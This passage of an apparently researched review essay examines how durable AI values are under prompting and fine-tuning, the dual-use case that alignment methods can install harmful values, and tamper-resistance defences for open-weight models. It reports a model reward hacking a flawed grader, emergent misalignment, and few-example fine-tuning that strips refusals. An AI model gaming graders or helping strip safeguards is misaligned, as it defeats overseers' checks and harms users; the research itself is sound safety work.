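| After training to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

A prompt reversed about three-quarters of the trained change and about the same share of the original model's refusals. By this test, the new behaviour was roughly as deep as the safety training it replaced.

Reinforcement learning produced a more persistent behaviour in the same model. After training on coding problems with a flawed grader, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under its training system prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating.

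Zhao, Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to a default persona that influences all the others a model can adopt. Training that changes the default should affect behaviour under many prompts, while the effects of training in an unusual role should mostly stay in that role. They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models with four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins. The more the training prompt's persona differed from the default in the model's internal activity before training, the more closely the behaviour stayed tied to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

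The direction a prompt pushes in also seems to matter. *Side Effects of Character Training* covers all nine combinations of three trained characters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with prompts describing the same characters. The researchers scored each combination against each constitution and calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from training and how much from the prompt.

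| Constitution used for scoring | Due to training | Due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |

The loving model stayed loving under hostile prompts, but a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's character. The researchers find this encouraging and attribute it to the model's pretraining or original safety training. If they are right, a loving prompt moves the misaligned model back towards its earlier behaviour, while a hostile prompt has to overcome both the loving model's earlier training and its new training.

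The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and it would be less encouraging if someone first trained away the original safety behaviour. A good prompt also helps only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

Some values may be impossible to change by prompting. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with the World Values Survey, and also looked for the lightest intervention that would change each of ten values in two small models. Prompting was enough for 12 of the 20 model-value combinations. Two needed the model to reason before answering, five needed fine-tuning, and the researchers judged that one would need new pretraining.

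The grades were only partly reliable on a second dataset. All 12 values graded as promptable again changed with a prompt, but so did four of the five graded as needing fine-tuning, including power, which the team had described as deeply rooted. Only tradition resisted prompting in both models on both datasets. The study examined the models' original values, so it suggests which values would be hard to replace but does not directly test how long a replacement would last.

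Resistance to prompts is also a poor guide to resistance to training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because fine-tuning can easily remove safety behaviour, yet some of a model's decisions resist a legitimate operator's instructions. Adapters sometimes made those decisions harder to change by instruction.

### Further training and repair

The clearest evidence on the fourth test concerns refusals. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, January 2026) fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on a single example of a refused request. The attack success rates were as follows:

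| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |

Using 500 or 1,000 harmful examples pushed the rate close to 100%, and one safety example still brought it back to its original level. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, so the repaired models had not begun to refuse everything. The repair also worked when the harmful data included the same request as the safety example, paired with a harmful answer.

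An algorithm chose the example from 256 candidates by comparing the results with the original model's behaviour, so "one example" slightly understates the effort. But the choice was not critical. On a damaged Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, a single refusal from any of eleven narrower categories reduced the rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%.

The team explains the result by looking at the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. It split the gradient into components of sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and calculated the share that the k largest components account for:

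share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²).

In the four models examined, the 20 largest of several thousand components made up 86% to 95% of the total for a refusal. Different refusals pushed the weights in much the same directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training. One refusal can therefore have most of the effect of a large safety dataset.

Russinovich and colleagues had removed refusals with one prompt, and here one example restored them. If repairing a model takes as little training as damaging it, neither change is deep, and whoever trains the model last decides how it behaves. A company that runs its own model can ensure that it trains the model last, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot. A later user could restore a stripped copy's refusals in minutes, but only if they knew the refusals were missing and wanted them back.

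Restoring refusals would not necessarily restore a model's other values, which the attack success rate does not measure.

Most of the evidence on reversing broader changes comes from studies of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues' small repair also worked with correct answers from a different subject, but they limit the claim to this type of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to make a 14-billion-parameter model immune to bad advice, but the immunity disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the answers. The last round of training determined the model's behaviour in that study too.

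Values that took more training to install seem to last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a direct test with models that had received their intended values from the start of pretraining. Training on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material lowered these models' scores on two tests of values, but they still scored higher than models that had received their values later. Their refusals were no more durable than those of the other models. The attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% in all the models, unless the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples.

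Jagadeesh and colleagues tested resistance to deliberately harmful data by fine-tuning two models to give bad medical advice. The first had received no reinforcement learning, and the second had received the added training in good traits. Both gave worse medical answers afterwards. On three tests of alignment outside medicine, the first lost between 0.27 and 0.46 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second lost between 0.07 and 0.16. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Because the first model had received no reinforcement learning, a long period of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection as the training in good traits.

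### Larger models

Most of these experiments used open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and some of the results may not hold for larger ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each of 12 open-weight models on insecure code twice and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became broadly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The consistent effect appeared only above 200 billion parameters, which may be why Domingues and colleagues, who tested nothing that large, saw no clear relation with size.

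The models had usually learned most of the coding task before their answers on other subjects became misaligned, and stopping training before that happened preserved 93% of the learning on average. A brief test on a small model could therefore miss a change that longer training would produce in a large one.

Of the four tests, researchers have run only transfer to unrelated topics on open-weight models of this size. The email experiment used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompting experiments on trained characters and refusals used models of 4 and 7 billion. OpenAI tested prompts and further training on one of its own models, but the values were good ones installed with heavy training. Researchers have tried one-example repair on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a ten-example version on GPT-4.1, but both concerned refusals. They have barely tested how well a large open-weight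 model keeps its replacement values while using tools or after further training.

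## The argument that alignment methods serve any set of values

If a small dataset can change a model's values, anyone with values to install could use the same method. Several alignment researchers have drawn this conclusion about their own field. As numbered steps, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. An alignment method takes the target values as an input.
2. The cost of running the method hardly depends on which values someone chooses.
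3. People with harmful aims can obtain the weights of capable models and run the method on them.
4. So progress in cheap alignment is also progress in cheap replacement of values, for those people as well as for everyone else.

Step 4 follows if the three premises hold, but it claims only that replacing a model's values becomes easier. Concluding that this would cause more harm requires a further premise about what the altered models can do and how many people they reach.

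### Whether the values are an input

Some of the best evidence for premise 1 comes from people who built such a method. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful answers. The team started with a model that was trained only to be helpful and often complied with harmful requests. The model criticised its own answers using a written principle and rewrote them, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against 16 principles, and the team used its preferences to train the assistant further by reinforcement learning. Earlier methods had used tens of thousands of human judgements for the same purpose.

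Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and the procedure would work just as well with others. They expected that it could also give a model a particular persona. They warned that lowering the barrier to training makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", and that the fine-tuning stage may be especially accessible because it needs no complex reinforcement learning. Anthropic's short summary of the method repeats the warning. Maiya and colleagues later ran a loving constitution and a saboteur's constitution through the same pipeline, which directly demonstrates premise 1.

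The need for a helper model that will apply the chosen principles is probably a minor obstacle to using these methods with any set of values. A model with strong safety training might refuse to write or judge answers according to a malicious constitution. But Bai and colleagues began with a model that had no harmlessness training, versions of open-weight models that do not refuse requests are publicly available, and Maiya and colleagues used a larger model to write the saboteur's answers.

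Premise 1 also doesn't describe all alignment research. Consistency training rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other, without anyone supplying values. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that it can amplify misaligned behaviour that is already coherent, and warns that an adversary could use it for that purpose. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. They see no similarly direct path from this work to misuse, because it doesn't aim to change a model's goals, but they add that a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. Methods like these preserve a model's existing values, so they can also serve harmful values once someone has installed them.

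### Whether some values cost more to install

Premise 2 is almost trivially true of computing, because the amount a training run needs depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. The number of examples needed can vary with the values, though. In some of Chen and colleagues' political experiments, training a model to give left-leaning answers took less data than training it to give right-leaning ones, and values that are rare in the pretraining text may need more examples. Neither difference has much to do with whether the values are harmful.

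Harmful behaviour might still be cheaper for another reason. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why undoing alignment should be easier than doing it. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose D₁ is a large pretraining dataset, D₂ a much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ a still smaller set of new examples. As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both older datasets, and their theorem relates the two rates:

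rate of loss on D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of loss on D₁.

For Olmo 3's training data, the ratio |D₁| / |D₂| is about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and have a particular statistical form, conditions that real training does not fully meet.

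To test the theory, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved copies at three points during training. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training loss was lower when later copies imitated earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. This is suggestive, but the two directions used different target texts, and some of the gap may only mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

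Even if the theory is right, it concerns a return to what the model learned in pretraining. Removing refusals should be easy because a base model has few of them. Adding a particular political or religious doctrine doesn't have that advantage, and a doctrine added with a small dataset should be as easy to lose as any other small change. This fits the evidence that one safety example can restore refusals.

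Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared more directly how hard it is to undo a model's safety training and to restore it. They used six fine-tuning methods to make four open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried to repair two of the models with the same methods. Thirteen examples, one for each category of harm, were enough to weaken refusals in every model except Gemma 2, which resisted most of the methods. The most effective method for damaging the models differed from the most effective one for repairing them, which lowered general ability in one of the two models. Repeated rounds of damage and repair made further changes harder in both directions. Damage and repair are therefore not equally difficult, but this work concerns refusals and is little guide to whether one political outlook would be harder to train into a model than another.

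Broadly malicious values may even be easier to instil than narrowly bad behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad answers only on the training subject, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict emergent misalignment. The persona account also suggests that malicious values should be easy to instil, because the stereotypical villain is a familiar character in fiction.

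Premise 2 therefore needs restating. The effort needed to instil values in a model depends on how well the model already represents them and how far they are from its usual values, but not systematically on whether they are good. This weaker version is enough for the argument, because plenty of harmful ideologies are well documented. The toy calculation of persona odds also suggests that the extra effort would protect people only if the ideology were very obscure.

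### The alignment paradox

In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) make a bolder claim than premise 2, arguing that the better a developer aligns a model, the easier it may become for an adversary to give it the opposite values. They use "misalign" neutrally, to mean realigning a model to opposing values.

Their reasoning is that a model needs a sense of what is bad in order to avoid it, and alignment training sharpens that sense. Once the network represents the difference between good and bad cleanly, separately from everything else it has learned, someone may be able to reverse its behaviour on that dimension alone. The model would stay as fluent and knowledgeable as before. West and Aydin call this sign inversion, and illustrate it with a model's answers about Vladimir Putin. Let v(x) be the network's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it gives a neutral answer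 to question x. The states before a favourable answer and a hostile one are then roughly

v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + c and v⁻(x) ≈ v(x) − c,

where c is the same list of numbers for every question. Adding c pushes the model towards praise, and subtracting it pushes the model towards criticism. The more cleanly the model separates the two kinds of answer, the more reliable the push.

West and Aydin describe two other forms of the paradox, neither of which requires access to the model's weights. One uses prompts. Theoretical work suggests that a long enough prompt can amplify any trace of misbehaviour left in a model, but West and Aydin think that removing the trace would make the model better at distinguishing good from bad, and so make hostile prompts more effective. The other uses a second model, a "value editor", to rewrite the first model's answers to suit different values. An autocratic government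 could offer a foreign chatbot through its own website and edit the answers before users see them, even if the chatbot's weights were secret. West and Aydin argue that a well-aligned chatbot would help someone train the editor, because it is good at telling acceptable text from unacceptable text.

Nardo (2023) had made a similar argument about characters in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which is named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Specifying a character requires defining traits such as politeness and honesty, which are complicated concepts, and then stating how much of each the character has, which takes only a number. If the character has 20 traits and each is either present or reversed, 20 more bits are enough to specify its opposite, even if the original took thousands. A developer who has produced a helpful character has therefore done most of the work of producing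 its opposite.

A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, suggests that alignment training does not make a trait's opposite easier to produce when the trait is simple and the training text already contains both. This seems right for many values. A model learns what cruelty looks like from pretraining, and probably what support for Putin looks like too, so alignment training may add little that an attacker can use. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formalises the Waluigi effect by treating a model as a combination of personas, but this only shows how the effect could arise.

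West and Aydin's article is an opinion piece and doesn't compare weakly and strongly aligned versions of a model. In the closest test, Ji and colleagues trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety fell faster during the unsafe training and they ended up less safe. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial fall was also steeper in models with more pretraining and in larger models, though the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

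This is what the paradox predicts, but Ji and colleagues explain it differently. They think models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further, and that this tendency is strongest in the models that have moved furthest from it. The decline slowed as models neared their original behaviour. If they are right, alignment makes the aligned values easier to lose without making the opposite values easier to reach.

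Other results point the opposite way. Gemma 2 started with strong safeguards and was the hardest to damage of the four models Zhang, Li and colleagues tested. OpenAI's extra reinforcement learning in good traits seemed to protect a model against later training on bad medical advice, and hostile prompts hardly changed Maiya and colleagues' loving character. These comparisons are confounded, since Gemma 2 differs from the other models in many ways besides its safety training, but all three results would be surprising if the paradox were strong and general.

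If a model's malicious personas come from alignment training, that would be good evidence for West and Aydin. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a set of patterns in the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Suppressing these patterns during training on bad advice lowered the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while suppressing random patterns changed nothing. With the patterns added, the original model gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But that model had already had alignment training, so the results don't show whether the patterns date from pretraining or from alignment. Suppressing the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so they may represent more than a general persona. And *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence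 that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

The paradox is therefore plausible but unproven. The dual-use argument does not depend on it, because premise 2 requires only that instilling opposed values takes about as much effort as instilling the original ones.

### Who can run the methods, and who would want to

Anyone can obtain the weights of an open-weight model, so the first half of premise 3 is true by definition. The second half depends on the method. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. They compare what a censor would need at each stage of a model's development.

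| Way of controlling a model | Access needed | Computing | Expertise | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | The pretraining process | Very high | High | Fundamental |
| Alignment training | The weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Persistent |
| Instructions and filters at the time of use | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Superficial |

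The rating in the middle row looks too high for a small model, given how quickly Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained theirs. "Moderate to high" is probably still fair for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Ball and Hackemann worry mainly about governments and the companies that train the models. They pay less attention to people who fine-tune someone else's model, who have fewer resources and reach fewer users. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge their decisions.

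People who make this argument can point to real cases. Chinese rules from 2023 require generated content to follow "socialist core values". China's internet regulator reportedly expects developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half of the prompts to be declined concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk announced changes to answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok. The company apparently made the changes through the system prompt, and some of them led Grok to praise Hitler. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Some Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the available training text reflects Chinese censorship.

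The few-example results weaken one reason for worrying less about fine-tuners than about governments and large companies, since retraining a model no longer takes large resources. Fine-tuners' limited reach is a stronger reason. Someone who wants help with a crime needs only a model that doesn't refuse. Replacing a model's values is useful mainly when other people will use the model or when it will act with little supervision. Governments and large companies already have millions of users, while a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to find people to use it.

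The low cost of few-example methods also matters least to the actors with the most reach. A government that can demand tens of thousands of test questions can afford a large training dataset. It would gain more from alignment that is precise and hard to undo, so research on resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) may help it more than few-example methods. Ball and Hackemann discuss but do not endorse the libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for people living under censorship.

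They also consider the objection that a government can ban foreign models, as China does. A ban only removes a source of information, whereas a model aligned to the government's views can replace it. Part of their remedy is to have many competing models. Open weights help because anyone can retrain a censored model, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek-R1, so on this part of the argument, releasing weights may do more good than harm.

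### Starting from a base model

Another objection is that people with harmful aims never needed alignment methods, because they can start from a base model, which has no safeguards to remove. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that base models can, without further training, produce output about as risky as that of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. Some developers, including the makers of Olmo 3, publish the base model alongside the finished assistant. If base models are already public, better alignment methods would seem to add little risk.

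The objection holds for single harmful answers, but not for values. A base model has no stable character, so someone who wants it to recommend one party's policies to everyone who asks for advice has to give it a character, usually by training it. Alignment methods that need only a few examples make that easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue more generally that alignment techniques make a system predictable and useful, and that without them catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, in many cases perhaps practically impossible.

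Base models strengthen premise 3, because they give people with harmful aims a second starting point. The objection does refute the idea that aligning a model before release makes the release more dangerous, or that publishing only the base version could make it safer.

### Misalignment, misuse and the amount of harm

If people with harmful aims could align models easily, the harm would depend on what the models can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive task. Such a system might take power from humanity if it pursued goals its designers never intended, but if it reliably pursued its operators' goals, they could use it to dominate everyone else. Solving the first problem therefore seems to make the second worse.

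Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this trade-off is inescapable. Suppose A is the group whose goals the system shares. People outside A are at risk, because the system gives their interests no weight. If A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside, and the purely conceptual argument fails. But in practice, a later user can apply the same techniques again and replace A with a smaller group. This practical argument relies on premises 1 and 3, which explain why they find the trade-off more convincing in practice than in theory.

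The risk of misuse also depends on whether alignment is static or dynamic. A system has static alignment if its goals match its operator's now, and dynamic alignment if they keep matching when the operator's goals change. Dynamic alignment makes the system less likely to drift from its operator's goals, but more useful for a long and changing criminal plan. Corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system, involves a similar tradeoff because whoever controls the system can correct it towards harmful goals. A highly capable system that valued resisting misuse might protect itself, but its developer would have to install that value securely, and customers may not want an assistant that refuses them.

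Present systems are far less capable, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect any trade-off to be less severe for them. The objection about capability and reach is strongest for these systems. Replacing a model's values gives it no new knowledge. A small model with vile opinions and a dozen users does little damage, while a slight political slant in an assistant with a hundred million users could do a great deal. Step 4 therefore can't establish that a particular release is dangerous. That depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow.

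Stopping alignment research would be a poor response. Ball and Hackemann reject it, citing reported suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment and the growing damage that poorly aligned systems could do as they act more independently. Such systems can cause accidents wherever people use them, even when no one intends harm. Withholding research would also make it harder to repair models whose refusals have been removed, since the same methods can restore them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would put more weight on measures that reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, such as independent assessments before deployment, clear liability for harm, and less of a race between developers.

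### Publishing methods, datasets and weights

The argument applies most fully to methods, but keeping them secret would achieve little. Low-rank adapters, direct preference optimisation and constitutional training are all public, and 13 examples can already be enough to remove refusals. A new method that halved that number would hardly change who could remove them, while withholding it would deprive developers and people repairing damaged models of a useful tool. The case for restraint is stronger when a paper's main contribution is a better way to defeat safeguards. Such a paper can report the result and omit the details that would let a reader repeat it. Ball and Hackemann ask alignment researchers to discuss misuse more seriously, and cite a review of impact statements at a 2020 conference that found most of them superficial.

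A dataset is less neutral than a method, because someone has already chosen the values it teaches. Writing the examples is also the skilled part of the work, so publishing them spares later users most of the effort. This is a good reason to share a polished set of extremist answers only with researchers who need to check a result. A finished adapter calls for even more caution, since its user doesn't have to train anything.

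Withholding datasets can't cover every case. Training on a hundred answers about country music shifted GPT-4.1's politics, and nobody could sensibly keep opinions about music secret. Withholding datasets meant to install good values also prevents outsiders from checking which values a developer chose. Hsiung and colleagues would accept that drawback to make safety training harder to undo.

Weights matter most, because they supply the capability that methods and datasets lack, and a developer cannot recall them once released. Ji and colleagues call open release a double-edged sword because it lets many people find and fix weaknesses, but could come to favour attackers if undoing alignment becomes easy enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that keeping powerful models in a few hands concentrates power, which is also a major cause of catastrophic misuse. They are unsure which effect is larger.

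A developer who accepts the argument should therefore worry much more about which weights to release than about keeping its alignment methods secret. It could also try releasing weights that resist retraining. If that worked, people with harmful aims could still download the model, but premise 3 would be false because they could not easily change its values.

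## Whether weights can be made to resist retraining

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. Someone with as much computing power as the original developer could also train a new model with no safeguards. A defence is worth having if undoing it takes many more examples than the ten or so that have been enough to remove refusals, and if it does not make the model worse for other users.

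### What a defender has to specify

Makers of safes have a similar problem, and they deal with it by limiting what they promise. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rating that guarantees a safe's resistance only for the first 15 minutes of an attack by an expert with common burglary tools.

A claim that weights resist tampering needs a threat model, which sets out what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. The defender has to state how much training the attacker can do, what data the attacker has, and which changes to the weights the claim covers. The amount of training is usually given as a number of steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. A defence that withstands fine-tuning on a thousand examples may fail against fine-tuning on a million, or against someone who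 edits the weights directly.

The defender must also define a successful attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use two thresholds. Suppose F(θ) is a model's score on a forbidden subject and R(θ) its score on ordinary tasks. An attacker who turns the released weights θ into new weights θ′ has succeeded if

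F(θ′) > f and R(θ′) > u,

where f is the most forbidden ability the defender will tolerate and u is the least ordinary ability that leaves the model worth using. The second condition rules out attacks that recover the forbidden ability only by ruining the model. The defender has to accept a similar limit, since filling the weights with random numbers would make a model perfectly tamper-resistant and useless.

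Qi and colleagues also distinguish accidental removal of safeguards from deliberate attacks. A defence that stops most businesses from accidentally removing a model's refusals is useful even if an expert can beat it. Against deliberate misuse, the average effort needed to beat a defence matters less, because one success may be enough. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, acknowledges in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) that malicious users can strip out safeguards and that a single altered copy can then reach many people.

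### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, August 2024) describes one of the best-known attempts to build in tamper resistance, a method called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. The researchers first gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled the network's internal response to dangerous subjects. In each of 750 cycles, they then simulated short fine-tuning attacks on the model, measured how well the safeguard had survived, and adjusted the original weights so that the same tampering would work less well next time.

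In simplified form, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

a × (average of H(T(θ)) over the simulated attacks T) + b × D(θ).

Here T(θ) is the model after tampering, H measures how badly the safeguard has failed, D how much ordinary ability the model has lost, and a and b set the balance between the two. TAR reduces the harm a model does after tampering, whereas ordinary safety training reduces something like H(θ), the harm it does before anyone alters it.

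The choice of training objective made a large difference. Training the model to maximize the attacker's error raised that error for only the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which it fell again. The effect lasted when the objective was to make the tampered model as uncertain as possible about what to write on the forbidden subjects.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions in three fields relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. The questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but not the material itself.

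| Subject | No defence | Best alternative method, after tampering | TAR, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% |

TAR reduced performance on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In its developers' own tests, it was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at guarding a body of knowledge. After tampering, the attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the same model with only its original refusal training.

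Qi and colleagues later re-examined TAR's protection of knowledge, along with RepNoise, a defence whose developers had reported that a model still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Small changes to the tests made both defences fail, and sometimes a different random seed was enough. The original RepNoise test involved no randomness, so its result came, in effect, from a single run of one attack. Qi and colleagues also quote a claim that TAR could resist 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the claim in a later version of the TAR paper is only hundreds.

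Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods of removing dangerous biology knowledge from the same Llama 3 model. Fine-tuning could undo leading methods within 16 steps. Under the most effective tampering, accuracy on the biology questions returned to between 57% and 71% for seven of the methods, compared with 70% for the original model. The eighth method, TAR, kept accuracy down to 36%. But the TAR model scored 0.12 out of 1 for conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original, and often struggled to write fluently, so some of its resistance may have come from general damage to the model.

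### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Developers of these defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers estimate that the best withstand several hundred. Each group also chose its own attacks and measures, which made the defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with an added defence. Two of the nine kinds of tampering used harmless data to imitate accidental tampering, and the rest were malicious.

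The team tuned each attack to each model and counted a result only if general ability fell by no more than a tenth. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives little credit for useless answers. After the tampering that affected it most, every model scored above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

The differences between model families were modest and inconsistent. Under malicious tampering, the finished version of Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84, and other Qwen3 models showed a similar gap. In the Llama family, the finished versions usually did worse than the base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the answers. Both versions refused about equally often after tampering, but the finished ones wrote better replies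 to harmful requests. These results give little support to either side of the alignment paradox debate, because more alignment training did not consistently make a model easier or harder to corrupt.

Of the five defended models, only two showed even a partial improvement.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | General ability before tampering | Worst harm score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.45 | 0.88 |
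| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 |

CRL trains a model to keep its internal responses to harmful and harmless text far apart. It gave some protection against accidental damage, lowering the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but almost none against deliberate tampering. TAR's worst harm score was lower than CRL's, but the TAR model had lost more than half of its general ability before anyone tampered with it. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers.

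The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Two of the seven cut the Llama models' general ability scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, and malicious tampering still brought the average harm score to at least 0.70.

Larger model size did not help either. Under one of the attacks, harm scores reached 0.93 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for the 8B version, and 0.86 for Qwen3 32B and 0.81 for Qwen3 8B. These larger-scale tests were preliminary, but they suggest that a developer can't count on a model's size to protect its refusals.

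Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, which trained the model briefly on mostly harmless data. After the team adjusted one defence for that attack, the harm score on Qwen3 8B was 0.07 instead of 0.56. With the same approach, a Llama base model still scored 0.41. These defences may suit a company that runs a fine-tuning service better than a developer who gives the weights away, because the company can limit the data and the length of training.

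In September 2026, Li and colleagues argued that most earlier methods suppress a model's outputs at release without slowing its later learning. They instead train a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material, identify the internal units that change most, and adjust those units in the original so that further training barely changes them. In a preliminary experiment on facts about invented authors, the units that changed in the throwaway copy also tended to change when the model later learned other facts about the same authors (rank correlation 0.617). Freezing the top tenth of them during that training reduced learning by about 24%, so roughly three-quarters of it didn't depend on changing those units.

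The finished method resisted later learning better than older methods on two tests of knowledge. But TAR and RepNoise also looked strong in their developers' own tests, so the new method needs testing by people who want to break it.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that defences against fine-tuning were vulnerable to simpler attacks than those they were built to withstand, because the harmful knowledge was still in the weights.

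### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer can avoid that problem by never teaching the model the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list, and a small trained classifier then judged whether documents with two or more of those terms were actually a concern. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the program flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

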